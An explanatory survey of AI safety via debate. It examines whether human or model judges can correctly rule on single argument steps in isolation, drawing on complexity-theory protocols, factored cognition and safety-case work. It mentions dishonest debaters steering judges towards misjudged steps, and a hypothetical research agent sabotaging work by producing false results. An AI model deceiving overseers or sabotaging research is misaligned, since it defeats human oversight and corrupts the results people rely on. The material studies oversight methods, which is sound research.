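# Whether single argument steps can be judged correctly in isolation

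## What does it mean to judge one argument step on its own?

Debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot work out or even check. Two AI systems defend different answers, a judge decides which of them wins, and the training rewards the winner. The judge may be a person or a model that imitates one. In recursive debate, the debaters split the disputed answer into smaller claims, choose one that they disagree about, and split that one in turn, until a single small step remains. The judge rules only on that step, and the ruling settles the entire dispute.

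The hope is that one step can be much easier to check than the whole argument. Someone untrained in accountancy could not tell whether a company's annual accounts are sound, but could tell that an invoice for £400 doesn't match an entry for £4,000. If the accounts are wrong, they contain an error, and someone who knows where it is can point to it. (Sometimes nobody knows where the error is, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments.) Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, argued that long arguments are usually long because they branch into many points and subpoints, and that any single line through them may be quite short.

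### A debate from start to finish

Suppose a choir of forty people wants the cheaper way to get to a concert in another city. The coach is cheaper than the train. The judge is the choir's treasurer, who has only a few minutes and doesn't want to study fare tables. The honest debater argues for the coach, and the dishonest one argues for the train.

The dishonest debater opens with "The train is cheaper" and supports it with two smaller claims, that train tickets for the choir cost £720 and that a coach costs £900. The honest debater accepts the price of the coach and that 720 is less than 900, but disputes the price of the train tickets.

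So the second round is only about the £720. The dishonest debater says a return ticket costs £27 and the choir gets a group discount of one third. Forty tickets at £27 come to £1,080, and a third off leaves £720. The honest debater accepts the fare and the arithmetic but objects to the discount.

In the third round, the dishonest debater defends the discount by saying that the railway takes a third off for groups of ten or more and that the choir has forty members. Both statements are true, but the honest debater replies that they don't establish the discount, because the same terms exclude trains that leave before 9.30 and the choir is booked on the 9.12. The treasurer reads these few lines and rules that the discount does not apply. The honest debater wins the round and therefore the debate, without the treasurer ever looking at the coach company's quotation or calculating a total for the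 forty members.

A *subclaim* is a smaller claim a debater offers in support of a larger one, as the £27 fare supports the £720 total. A *claim tree* has the main claim at the top, its subclaims underneath, and their subclaims under those. The end points of the tree are its *leaves*. A *step*, the smallest unit that goes to the judge, is one claim together with the subclaims or evidence a debater offers for it. A *local check* is a ruling on one step by a judge who has not seen the rest of the argument.

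Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, described the procedure to Filan, the host of an AI safety podcast, as a search through a tree of arguments. One debater has the tree in its head, and the other moves down it looking for a flawed leaf. If the search ends at a sound leaf, that is evidence that the whole tree is sound. She added that this holds only if the searching debater plays well, because the judge learns very little when a poor searcher finds no flaw.

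### Three different questions for the judge

"Judging a step" can mean several tasks with different requirements. The judge may have to decide whether a subclaim is true. If the debaters had disagreed about when the choir's train leaves, the treasurer would have needed a timetable, because reasoning alone could not have settled it.

The treasurer's actual question was whether the subclaims together support the larger claim. The claim that they do is the *implication step*. A judge can sometimes rule on an implication step without knowing whether the subclaims are true, or even what they mean. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, a very abstract part of mathematics. Both debaters accept that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but one debater denies that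 this free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the denial is inconsistent with what both debaters have accepted. Irving and colleagues expected this to leave readers uneasy, and they left open whether people are good at checking logical statements full of words they don't understand.

The judge may instead have to say which of two answers is better. This is often easier, because many claims are hard to call true or false. For example, it is hard to say whether "The choir's usual discount applies" is false or just meaningless if the choir has never had a discount. But a comparison only ranks the answers the debaters have put forward. The better of two cost estimates can still be a bad one, so a judge who prefers it has not shown that it is right.

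### The isolation assumption

Whichever question the judge faces, recursive debate assumes that a judge who sees only the step will reach the same verdict as a careful judge who knows everything relevant, including the rest of the argument, the source material and any background facts.

A little notation helps here. Let J(s) be the actual judge's verdict on step s alone, and let J\*(s, C) be a careful judge's verdict on s together with the full context C. The isolation assumption is then

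J(s) = J\*(s, C).

Now put the careful judge in the same narrow position, with only the step to look at, and write that verdict as J\*(s). The assumption holds if two simpler equations do:

- J\*(s) = J\*(s, C). The step contains enough information, so a careful judge would not change the verdict on learning the rest.
- J(s) = J\*(s). The actual judge uses the information in the step as well as a careful judge would.

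A ruling on a step can be wrong because the step leaves something out or because the judge misreads it. If the honest debater had forgotten to mention the rule about early trains, the treasurer would have seen only a large group and a discount for large groups, and even careful reading would not have produced the right ruling. If the step had included the rule and the treasurer had misread 9.12 as 9.42, the step would have been fine and the mistake would have been the treasurer's. More text would fix the omission, but it would not prevent the misreading and might make such mistakes more likely. Preventing the misreading would take a more careful judge.

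### Where the assumption came from

In the original debate proposal, by Irving and colleagues, the judge sees the whole debate rather than one step in isolation. Two agents state their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads all of this before choosing a winner. In their example, the agents debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate leaves out other considerations, such as the beaches and the average temperatures. The full reason for the right answer is the entire tree of points and counterpoints, which is too large to show anyone, but a single path is evidence about the tree if strong opponents chose it. The paper compares this to Go, where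 an amateur who could not evaluate the moves can still learn from one game which of two professionals is probably stronger.

The judge in the 2018 paper follows only one path through the argument but sees all of it. The paper discusses isolated judging mainly as a worry. A debate might run to 100 statements while the judge can take in only three at a time, and the judge might lose the thread even though each step can be checked by itself. Complexity theory gives some reason to think that such a narrow window can be enough. The paper is less confident about human judges, because the restriction might make them weaker or more prone to error.

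The stronger idea, that people could do useful work on a fragment while knowing nothing of the whole, came from research on *factored cognition*. The hypothesis is that many small pieces of thinking, each done with little context, can together answer hard questions. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a project page from a research non-profit, introduces it with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question and can hand up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself, each with 15 minutes too. Every copy then gets 100 assistants of its own, and so on. The practical motive was that if people think in explicit actions within narrow contexts, a machine learning model can learn to imitate those actions, and the work can be scaled up by using the model repeatedly.

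Ought (2018) described the pieces as "small, mostly context-free", with supervisors who do not know the big picture. It reported about 100 participant-hours of early experiments. Much of the difficulty comes from the context that the pieces still need. Ought (2020) later tried the idea directly on arguments by having participants evaluate claim trees one step at a time.

Research on debate made the same change in 2019, for a different reason. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in which human debaters argued over physics puzzles. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes per debate. Free-form debates fell well short. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered attention away from the weak parts of the argument. The debates were unreliable even when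 smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team wanted a format in which the honest debater could make the judge decide on the exact point where the argument failed.

They responded with a debate format that uses explicit recursion. In each round, both debaters write an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters, then raise objections to each other's arguments. The debater who receives an objection either concedes it or challenges it, and one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches a fixed depth, the judge decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with or without the objection attached. That decision settles the whole debate. In the team's sample debate, a dispute over whether there are nine or eight primes up to 20 narrows to whether there are five or four up to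 10, and then to whether there are two or one between 5 and 10. The judge then has to check only five numbers, of which only 7 is prime.

Even these rules don't fully isolate the last round. The judge also receives the earlier rounds and may read them to find out what the final claims mean. I think this is more than a convenience, because the last claim may not make sense without what came before. A judge who reads back is no longer making a local check, and saves less effort with each earlier round they have to read.

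Training can tolerate some judging errors. Barnes and colleagues point out that honesty is the best strategy as long as the judge prefers it more than half the time against every dishonest strategy. That condition is hard to meet because debaters choose which step the judge sees, so accuracy on randomly chosen steps is a poor guide. A judge who rules correctly on 95 steps in 100 could still decide most debates wrongly if the dishonest debater knows how to steer them to the other five. To account for this, the 2019 rules let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

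### What a safety case asks of the judge

Researchers are still working on recursive debate. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) presents it as a promising way to widen the class of problems that a debate can settle accurately. The clearest account of what it would require of judges is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It sets out how a developer might argue for the safety of an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. Debate training is meant to make the agent honest, and human judges rule only on the final subproblem.

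One of the sketch's key assumptions is "good human input", meaning that human judgments, or a model's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions judges face. Buhl and colleagues divide this into a limit on human judges' systematic errors about reality and a limit on the simulation's systematic departures from human judgments. They worry less about random mistakes, which should average out over training.

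They suggest running trial debates to gather evidence. In mathematics, a developer could compare verdicts with known answers, though good results there may not carry over to subjects without known answers. In those subjects, the developer could look for familiar biases but would have to accept that this might miss unfamiliar ones. It is also unclear how small the systematic error must be. They expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the whole case, but are tentatively optimistic that better tools, a better choice of judges, and rules against claims that people tend to misjudge would help.

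Most of this concerns J(s) = J\*(s), or how well the judge uses the information in the step. The sketch discusses whether that information is sufficient under a separate heading, on whether the structure of debate favours the truth. It warns that a debater could define the same term differently in different subclaims, and that judges who see only the leaves might not notice. Even an excellent judge would miss it. A developer who scored each verdict in trial debates against the step alone could therefore report very accurate judges even if the debate rewarded false answers.

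With shifting definitions, a subclaim is ambiguous, and the dishonest debater relies on whichever reading suits the step under dispute. Context matters even when the wording is clear, because facts found elsewhere can change the correct verdict on a step. For example, the ruling on the choir's discount would change if the choir could rebook on a later train. Composition is a problem because small errors can add up even when the judge rules sensibly on every step. A budget made entirely of plausible guesses, each slightly low, can come out far below the real cost.

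## When is a single local check provably enough?

A judge who sees only one step can settle a whole dispute with certainty if the argument is a computation and one debater writes down everything the computation does. The proofs come from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time and memory they take. They show what properties a step needs for the isolation assumption to hold, but most of them replace the human judge with a program, so they can't show that people judge steps well.

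### What debate can reach in theory

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Polynomial means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. The running time can grow far faster, because the computer can reuse its memory. For example, a program that works out who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play may have to go through an enormous number of games, but it only needs to store one game at a time.

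In 2018, Irving and colleagues showed that debate can answer every question in PSPACE even if the judge is a program H that must finish in polynomial time. They built up to this one move at a time. With no debaters, H has to answer the question q by itself. With one debater, who proposes a solution x, H only has to check x. With two debaters, Alice chooses x, Bob chooses a reply y, and Alice can win if

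∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that she has some move x that makes the judge say yes whatever Bob replies. With polynomially many turns, the formula becomes a long alternation of "there is a move" and "for every reply", and every problem in PSPACE has a formula of this kind. So for each of these problems there is a polynomial-time judge for whom perfect play produces the right answer.

Recursive debate needs more than this. The judge in the theorem may read the entire debate, and the theorist may pick whichever judge suits the problem. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results only as analogies. They infer that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do, and they leave open whether people are above that level.

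One of their examples does come down to a single check. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below 2^100, a range of more than 10^30 numbers, and how many of them are in the lower half. Subtraction gives the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after 100 rounds they disagree about one number. The judge, who until then has only added and subtracted, tests whether that number is prime.

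This works because two correct halves can't add up to a wrong total, so at least one half is still wrong after every split. It also matters that the answer to the last question, whether a number is prime, doesn't depend on anything the debaters said.

### One gate out of a million

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little of a debate the judge has to read. They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no function f, written DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input or the debaters' messages, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest debater plays well. The debaters may write as much as they like without adding to this number.

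Their main protocol uses a *circuit*, a fixed network of gates. Each gate takes two bits and outputs one by a simple rule. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. A circuit can carry out any computation on inputs of a fixed length, though it may need very many gates.

A very small circuit could decide whether the choir's concert can go ahead. The organist is free (1), the pianist is not (0), the hall is free (1) and its heating works (1). There are three gates:

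- Gate 1, somebody can accompany: organist OR pianist
- Gate 2, the hall is usable: hall AND heating
- Gate 3, the concert can go ahead: gate 1 AND gate 2

All three should output 1. Alice argues that the final output is 0, and she has to write down a value for every gate. Suppose she writes 0 for gate 1, 1 for gate 2 and 0 for gate 3. Bob may point to one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs, and he points to gate 1. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's 0 for gate 1, and the gate's two inputs, 1 and 0. Everyone knows the layout of the circuit, so the judge knows that gate 1 is an OR gate and should output 1 here, and Alice loses.

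Alice could have put the error in a different gate, but she couldn't have avoided one. If every value follows from its inputs, the gates next to the input are right, the gates they feed are right too, and so on up to the output. A false output therefore requires at least one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. If Alice instead writes a correct record that ends in 1, Bob points to the output gate and wins, since he was arguing for 1. If the true output is 0, Alice can write the correct record, and Bob will have nothing to point to.

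The judge rules only on an implication step, which is whether a gate's output follows from the inputs Alice wrote for it. Alice's 0 at gate 3 is false, but it does follow from the 0 and the 1 she wrote as inputs. If Bob had sent the judge to gate 3, the judge would rightly have found nothing wrong with the step. Nothing elsewhere in Alice's record could change what an AND gate does with a 0 and a 1, so in the earlier notation, J\*(s) = J\*(s, C) holds exactly. Bob has to find the broken gate, which he can do by running the circuit himself.

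It takes log₂(size) bits to name one gate in a circuit, where the size is the number of gates. The judge then reads three more bits, so

DQC(f) ≤ log(size) + 3.

For a circuit of 2^20 gates, a little over a million, this comes to 23 bits, of which 20 are Bob's pointer. Doubling the circuit's size adds one bit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this method "cross-examination". Elsewhere below, the word means questioning a copy of a debater that has not seen the later rounds. That technique extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP.

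They also describe a protocol that looks more like recursive debate. The debaters walk from the output gate towards the input instead of writing everything down. If Alice says that an AND gate outputs 0, she must name one of its inputs that is 0. If that input comes from an OR gate, Bob, who says it is 1, must name one of the OR gate's inputs that is 1. Eventually they reach a bit of the original input, which the judge looks up, so the judge checks a fact instead of an inference. The number of bits to read is at most one more than the circuit's depth (the length of its longest chain of gates). For a circuit with 2^20 gates and a depth of 1,024, that would be up to 1,025 bits instead of 23.

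### From reading the whole debate to reading one gate

The gate-checking protocol also removes a limitation of the 2018 theorem, in which the judge has to run a polynomial-time program over the whole debate. A circuit can carry out that program. The debaters first hold their debate as before. Alice then writes down the value of every gate in the *judge's* circuit, as it would run on that debate, and Bob points to one of them. The judge checks only that small piece of the reasoning and no longer has to read the debate and reason about it.

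Since the judge's circuit has polynomially many gates, the cost is the logarithm of a polynomial, which is a constant multiple of log n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse and arrive at an exact match:

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}.

The "/poly" means that the program may also use an advice string of polynomial length, which can depend on the input's length but not its contents. For the converse, they observe that a judge who reads only ℓ bits can read from fewer than 2^ℓ different places across all possible debates. If ℓ is a constant multiple of log n, that number is polynomial, so a table of polynomial size can describe everything the judge might do.

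The judge must also read at least log n bits to compute a function that depends on all n bits of its input, and letting the judge choose at random what to read lowers this minimum by at most a small constant. The paper's example is a million-bit input that takes only about 20 queries, however complex the problem, but 20 is the lower bound. The upper bound depends on the judge's circuit, and with n² gates it would be 43. That is still tiny, but neither figure includes the effort of learning the circuit, which the protocol assumes the judge already knows. A person who had to find out what gate 714,302 is supposed to do would have to read a lot more than 23 bits.

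### When a step calls for human judgment

No gate can compute whether a scientific study is badly designed. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) had already dealt with computations in which some steps need a person. It uses Turing machines, which work through a computation one small step at a time, instead of circuits, but the idea is similar. At certain steps the machine writes out a question z, a string of fixed length l, and receives a yes-or-no answer O(z) from an oracle O. The oracle stands for human judgment and for anything else the machine has to look up, such as search results or sensor readings.

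The machine stands for a set of instructions in ordinary language. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. A program can do the statistics, but only a person can judge whether a flaw is clear.

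Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step, including her prediction of what a person would answer each time the machine asks. Bob names one step he says is wrong, along with the entries it relies on. The judge reads those entries and checks the step, asking the oracle at most one question. If Bob objects to a sum, the judge can check it without asking anyone. If he objects to Alice's claim that a particular study has no clear flaw, a human rater gets the question and the accompanying text.

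The number of human judgments therefore doesn't depend on the length of the computation. A person would rule on one study whether the review covered fifty or fifty thousand. The honest debater needs only slightly more time than it takes to carry out the instructions, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge can work quickly.

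Another protocol in the paper works by halving, as in the prime-counting example. Alice gives the machine's complete state halfway through its run, including everything in its memory, and Bob says whether the error is in the first or the second half. Repeating this on the half Bob picks narrows a run of a million steps to a single step in about 20 rounds. Because Alice gives the complete state each time, the judge can check that step without knowing how the machine got there.

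But the model assumes that the oracle's answer depends only on the question's text, z, so the same text gets the same answer wherever it occurs in the computation. The paper also covers oracles that answer at random, with fixed odds for each text. In the earlier notation, J\*(z) = J\*(z, C) is true by definition. Because the theorem assumes this, it can't be evidence that human judgments can do without context. Suppose a rater sees the text of a caffeine study and finds no clear flaw, but a correction published later shows that half of the students dropped out. In the model, either the correction is part of z or it has no bearing on the right answer. Whoever writes the instructions has to include it in z, and the judge's work grows with the length of z.

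The model also assumes that the oracle is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether debate could cope with an oracle that answers some questions wrongly, and they distinguish errors on a random set of questions from errors on an arbitrary one. The arbitrary case looks much harder, because a dishonest debater would steer towards the questions the oracle gets wrong. They list this danger under future work in their slides.

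A companion post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, adds that the computation has to break down into steps that people can judge. To argue that this is possible for anything an AI system does, the post uses the extended Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgment and the AI system's work are both computations, so a version that people can judge should exist and be only polynomially longer. That version can still be too long for a debater to write out. If it took the cube of the number of steps, a thousand steps would become a billion. Recursive debate avoids writing out every step by expanding only the part in dispute, but it runs into the problem of obfuscated arguments, which prover-estimator debate is meant to solve.

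### The right answer to the wrong question

These protocols rely on an opponent to find the bad step. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask what a judge can do with only one AI system, the *prover*, and no opponent. They ask this because debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and they doubt that developers can count on this.

Classical interactive proofs can check a single untrusted prover, but they need an exact mathematical description of the whole computation. They fail in general when part of the computation is an oracle that nobody can look inside. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method works for every such computation. Roughly, if the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers, the judge has to check them all.

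The relevant computations are those whose result doesn't depend on any small group of the oracle's answers. The oracle's questions and answers form a list of ℓ pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_ℓ, y_ℓ). A computation is *ε-robust* if, for every input, its output stays the same when at most εℓ of the pairs are changed. If a later question depends on an earlier answer, it is recomputed from the changed answer, and only the deliberate changes count towards the limit.

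Robustness makes spot checks worthwhile. In one of the protocols, the prover first commits to the whole list, using a cryptographic method that stops it from changing any entry later. The judge then picks 2/ε entries at random and puts those questions to the oracle. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the chance that the judge picks none of them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 14%. With ε at 1%, that means 200 checks, whether the computation involves ten thousand human judgments or ten million. (This version is only secure against provers with limited computing power.)

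The spot check shows that each sampled answer fits its question, which takes one oracle call per answer because the judge only has to check whether yᵢ = O(xᵢ). Chen and colleagues point out that checking whether xᵢ is the question the computation should have asked may take much more work. In the caffeine review, the prover might leave out the paragraph on drop-outs or paste in a different study. A rater could then correctly say that the study has no clear flaw as described, but the verdict would be useless to the review.

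Chen and colleagues therefore make the prover show separately that it derived its questions correctly. This is fairly simple if all the questions follow directly from the input. If some depend on earlier answers, one of their protocols works backwards through the computation level by level, using checksums to stop the prover from changing its claims between levels. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob is responsible for catching incorrectly derived questions. A single check is enough there only because he can object to any step, including those that copy text into a question.

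Some human tasks are probably robust. Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes anyway, so a result that a few wrong answers could overturn wouldn't mean much, and that rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people can add robustness. A review of several hundred studies may well reach the same conclusion despite a few bad rulings. But the dispute over the choir's discount depended on one rule about early trains, and one bad line can invalidate a long mathematical proof. Recursive debate is mainly meant for arguments like these, where a random spot check would probably miss the one line that matters.

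Chen and colleagues have another protocol that needs only one oracle call and no robustness, but the oracle's answers must follow a low-degree polynomial, and there is no obvious reason why human judgments would. All of their protocols give the judge a description of the computation. Chen and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks that we don't know how to carry out ourselves, even in principle.

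### What makes a step self-contained

Gates and machine steps have three properties that let a judge rule on them in isolation:

- *Fixed rules.* A table with four rows says what an AND gate does. Two judges can't reasonably differ about it, and the table doesn't change during the debate.
- *Fully written inputs.* Everything that the verdict depends on is in the step. This is less common than it sounds. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which Bob defends Lemma 23.8 by saying that it follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. A judge who has only that sentence can't check it. The theorem and the definition have to be there too.
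- *One meaning per symbol.* The 0 that Alice writes as the output of gate 1 is the same 0 that gate 3 takes as an input. Without this, every gate could pass its check and the final output could still be false.

The oracle's questions have these properties only because the model says so.

Proof assistants meet all three conditions for real arguments. In a proof assistant such as Lean, which is widely used, mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and the program checks each inference mechanically. As with the judge in the functor example, checking that a line follows from earlier ones doesn't require knowing what the theorem is about. If someone disputes a line in a Lean proof, they only need to look at that line and the definitions and results it uses.

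But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a college wants a proof that its booking software never gives the same room to two classes at once. A programmer writes a formal statement that covers only classes starting at the same time. Lean accepts the proof, and every line is valid, but the software puts a ten o'clock seminar in a room where a lecture runs from nine to eleven. Checking the lines of the proof can't reveal this mistake. A person has to compare the statement with what the college wanted, which isn't written in Lean.

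The 2023 debate paper is a mild example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised its main theorem in Lean, but they note that the formal protocol differs from the printed one in a few details, including the constants and the source of the debaters' random numbers. They advise readers to trust the formal version's constants if in doubt. Lean has therefore checked a theorem about a slightly different protocol, and readers have to decide for themselves whether the differences matter.

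This is still a large gain over an ordinary proof, because a person has to judge only one statement and the definitions behind it, and can leave thousands of inferences to the machine. However, that judgment is not a local check, because it depends on what people wanted, how they use the words, and often definitions in other files.

Nearly every step in an ordinary-language debate has some of this difficulty. There is no table of rules for deciding when a methodological flaw is "clear" or a price "reasonable". Words have more than one meaning, and a debater can switch between meanings without changing the wording. Debaters can also be vague, as the dishonest ones often were in the free-form debates that Barnes and colleagues ran, whereas Alice has to write 0 or 1 for every gate. And speakers routinely leave out facts that the verdict depends on, as the dishonest debater did with the rule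 about early trains. In this last case, the debaters can at least try to repair the step by adding the missing facts.

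## When does a step depend on the rest of the argument, and can that be written into it?

Some omissions are obvious to a judge who sees only one step. Others leave a step that looks complete and gets the wrong verdict.

### What can be missing from a step

The easiest omission to notice is the meaning of a word or symbol introduced earlier. *WildClaims* (2025), a study of the factual claims that chatbots make in conversation, gives the example "It was released in 2010", which nobody can check without knowing that "it" is the first iPad. Similarly, a step in a mathematical argument might use a letter defined ten lines earlier.

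A step can also rest on an unstated premise. "The library is shut, because it's Monday" is good reasoning in a town where the library shuts on Mondays. A judge who lives there supplies the premise without noticing, but one from elsewhere may reject the step.

Sometimes a fact outside a step makes a normally good inference fail. In the 1840s, Urbain Le Verrier inferred that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off its predicted path, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. He later made the same inference from a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit and proposed a planet called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Einstein showed in 1915 that Mercury strays because Newton's theory of gravity is slightly wrong so near the Sun. A judge who saw only "this planet strays from its predicted path, so an unseen body is pulling on it" would have had to give the same verdict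 both times.

Finally, answers can depend on one another. If a spare key is somewhere in a house, "it isn't upstairs" and "it isn't downstairs" may each be a reasonable guess, but they can't both be true. A judge who sees only one guess can't spot the conflict.

In a debate, an inference that an unstated fact cancels is more dangerous than an unexplained word. A judge who reads "it" can ask what "it" means, but the sentence about the straying planet gives the judge no reason to ask anything. The judge will miss the cancelling fact unless the honest debater knows it and raises it.

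### When the rest of the argument makes no difference

A judge can safely look at a step in isolation if, once the step is given, the rest of the argument doesn't change the probability that it is correct. Write V for the event that the step is correct, s for its text and C for everything else that might be relevant. The condition is then

P(V | s, C) = P(V | s).

Statisticians call this conditional independence. When it holds, a careful judge has no reason to change the verdict after reading the rest of the argument, so J\*(s) = J\*(s, C). This condition is stricter than a debate requires, because a probability can drop from 95% to 80% without changing the verdict from yes to no.

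Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A catalogue lists 1,000 birds, of which 940 can fly. Fifty of the 1,000 live in Antarctica, and of those, 45 are penguins and five are skuas and petrels, which fly. A debater offers the step "Number 612 is a bird, so it can fly." For a bird picked at random,

P(flies | bird) = 940/1,000 = 94%

P(flies | bird, lives in Antarctica) = 5/50 = 10%.

A judge who sees only the step should accept it, but should reject it on learning that the bird, number 612, lives in Antarctica. Adding "and lives in Antarctica" to the step helps, but more information could still change the verdict. If the bird is a skua, it can fly, and the judge should accept the step again.

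By contrast, the condition holds for the step "Number 612 is a penguin, so it can't fly." Penguins can't fly wherever they live, so the bird's address makes no difference. This step is no longer than the original one, but it starts from a more informative premise.

The 94% is an average of 10% for the fifty Antarctic birds and about 98% for the other 950. Likewise, any step's probability in isolation is its average probability across all the contexts in which it might appear. A judge can therefore do well on randomly chosen steps even if context matters a great deal, but this judge would be right only 10% of the time if a dishonest debater always picked Antarctic birds. So the condition has to hold in every context that a debater could steer towards.

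Formal work on debate still requires each question to contain everything needed to answer it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, uses an oracle that answers each question from its text alone.

### A last line that nobody could read alone

Rafael Harth put the context somewhere else in a series of posts on factored cognition. In his model of ideal debate, the first debater answers the question and then explains the answer with a list of statements that ends with an implication step. The second debater only points at one statement on the list, which may be the implication step. The first debater then either explains that statement in the same way or stops. Once the first debater stops, the judge rules on the last statement the second debater pointed at. If the judge is unsure, the first debater loses.

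Every statement s has a difficulty d(s), which depends on who the judge is. Harth sets the scale so that the judge can verify any statement with a difficulty of 1 or less. Only the final statement's difficulty counts, however hard the rest of the argument may be. The second debater will head for the hardest statement available, so the first debater should prepare the claim tree T whose hardest leaf is as easy as possible. The judge can cope if

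min over T of (max over leaves s of T of d(s)) ≤ 1.

Harth proves that ideal debate can handle exactly the answers in a set built up from easy statements. The set starts with everything the judge can verify directly, then adds every statement that those statements explain, then everything that the enlarged set explains, and so on. The proof assumes that the first debater is honest and that both debaters are as capable as possible.

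One of his examples is a proof in linear algebra, which he divides into seven claims. Most people don't know what its conclusion means. But one of the claims is only that

λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾,

and anyone who remembers school algebra can check it by multiplying out the right-hand side. If the second debater disputes this claim, the judge needs nothing from the rest of the proof. Other claims are less convenient. One requires looking up a theorem, and two require an explanation of specialist concepts.

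Harth also gave a sample debate about prime numbers, and a reader objected that its last line made no sense by itself. The line contained the equation y = a·b, but y was defined two levels further up. Someone who had followed the debate from the start would understand it, but the scheme was meant to have the judge look at as little of the tree as possible.

Harth agreed that nobody could judge the line alone, but he distinguished a statement from the words that express it. The same words can express different statements in different places, and a short line can depend on any amount of earlier material. A statement's difficulty includes that material, so he expects statements to become harder, other things being equal, as a debate goes on and each line relies on more earlier concepts.

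He thinks judges could still cope because good explanations hide complexity. In a better version of the linear algebra proof, one claim is that a positive number α with a certain property exists, and another uses that property to reach the conclusion. If the second debater disputes the conclusion, the judge can take α for granted and never see how to calculate it. If the second debater disputes that α exists, the judge checks the calculation without learning what α is for. In a longer proof, "there is a function with these properties" might replace pages of construction.

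With this reply, the model still holds, but its claim is weaker. "Only the final statement's difficulty counts", but that difficulty may include reading back through twenty definitions. Because this measure of difficulty can include any amount of context, it doesn't show how much context real steps need. Extra context makes the question longer in the oracle models and the statement harder in Harth's model, and none of these models shows that the added burden stays small.

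Some of what a judge needs is experience, which adding sentences to a step can't replace. In *Intuition*, another post in the series, Harth points out that judging the final statement is the one part of ideal debate that nobody can break down further, because it happens inside the judge's head. After years of practice, a chess master may see at a glance that a position is lost, while a beginner with the same position and a complete rulebook has all the relevant facts but can't see it. Buhl and colleagues have a similar worry about their safety case. Some truths may be accessible only through rules of thumb that people learn from many examples, which would reduce the range of questions that recursive debate can answer.

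### Answers that depend on one another

Suppose the dishonest debater claims that there is no spare key in the house, and supports this with two subclaims:

- A: there is no spare key upstairs.
- B: there is no spare key downstairs.

The honest debater saw the key in the house an hour ago but doesn't know which floor it is on. Asked about A alone or B alone, the honest debater can only say 50%, which is reasonable. But multiplying the two answers gives a 25% chance that A and B are both true, when the honest debater is sure that they aren't both true.

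Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list this problem of dependent answers among those they met while designing rules for debate. Their remedy is to condition each answer on the earlier ones. When one debater writes a series of questions, both debaters answer each question on the assumption that its author answered the previous ones correctly. The honest debater now gives A a probability of 50%, and gives B a probability of 0% if A is true. The calculation becomes

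P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = 0.5 × 0 = 0.

The correction matters more as the number of subclaims grows. If the key is equally likely to be in any of ten rooms, "it isn't in this room" is 90% likely for each room. Treating the ten answers as independent gives 0.9¹⁰, or a 35% chance that the key is in none of them. Conditioning each answer on the earlier ones gives 9/10, 8/9, 7/8 and so on down to 1/2, and then 0 for the last room, because the key must be there if it isn't in the other nine.

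Conditioning a step means stating the earlier claims it depends on as assumptions within the step. For example, "there is no key downstairs" becomes "there is no key downstairs, assuming there is none upstairs". This makes steps longer. If an argument rules out ten rooms one at a time, the claim about the tenth room must include nine assumptions. The judge also has to reason from assumptions that may be false, which isn't always easy.

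Conditioning also leaves out the honest debater's reason for giving the conditional claim about the downstairs rooms 0%. The honest debater saw the key, but that evidence may be in another part of the argument. Unless the honest debater brings it into the step, the 0% will look like a wild guess to a judge who sees only that claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues later made probabilities central to prover-estimator debate, in which one debater, the prover, breaks the problem into subclaims and the other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them. This makes the prover's job harder, because the estimator can defeat an argument by giving many of its subclaims low probabilities.

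### Evidence shown one piece at a time

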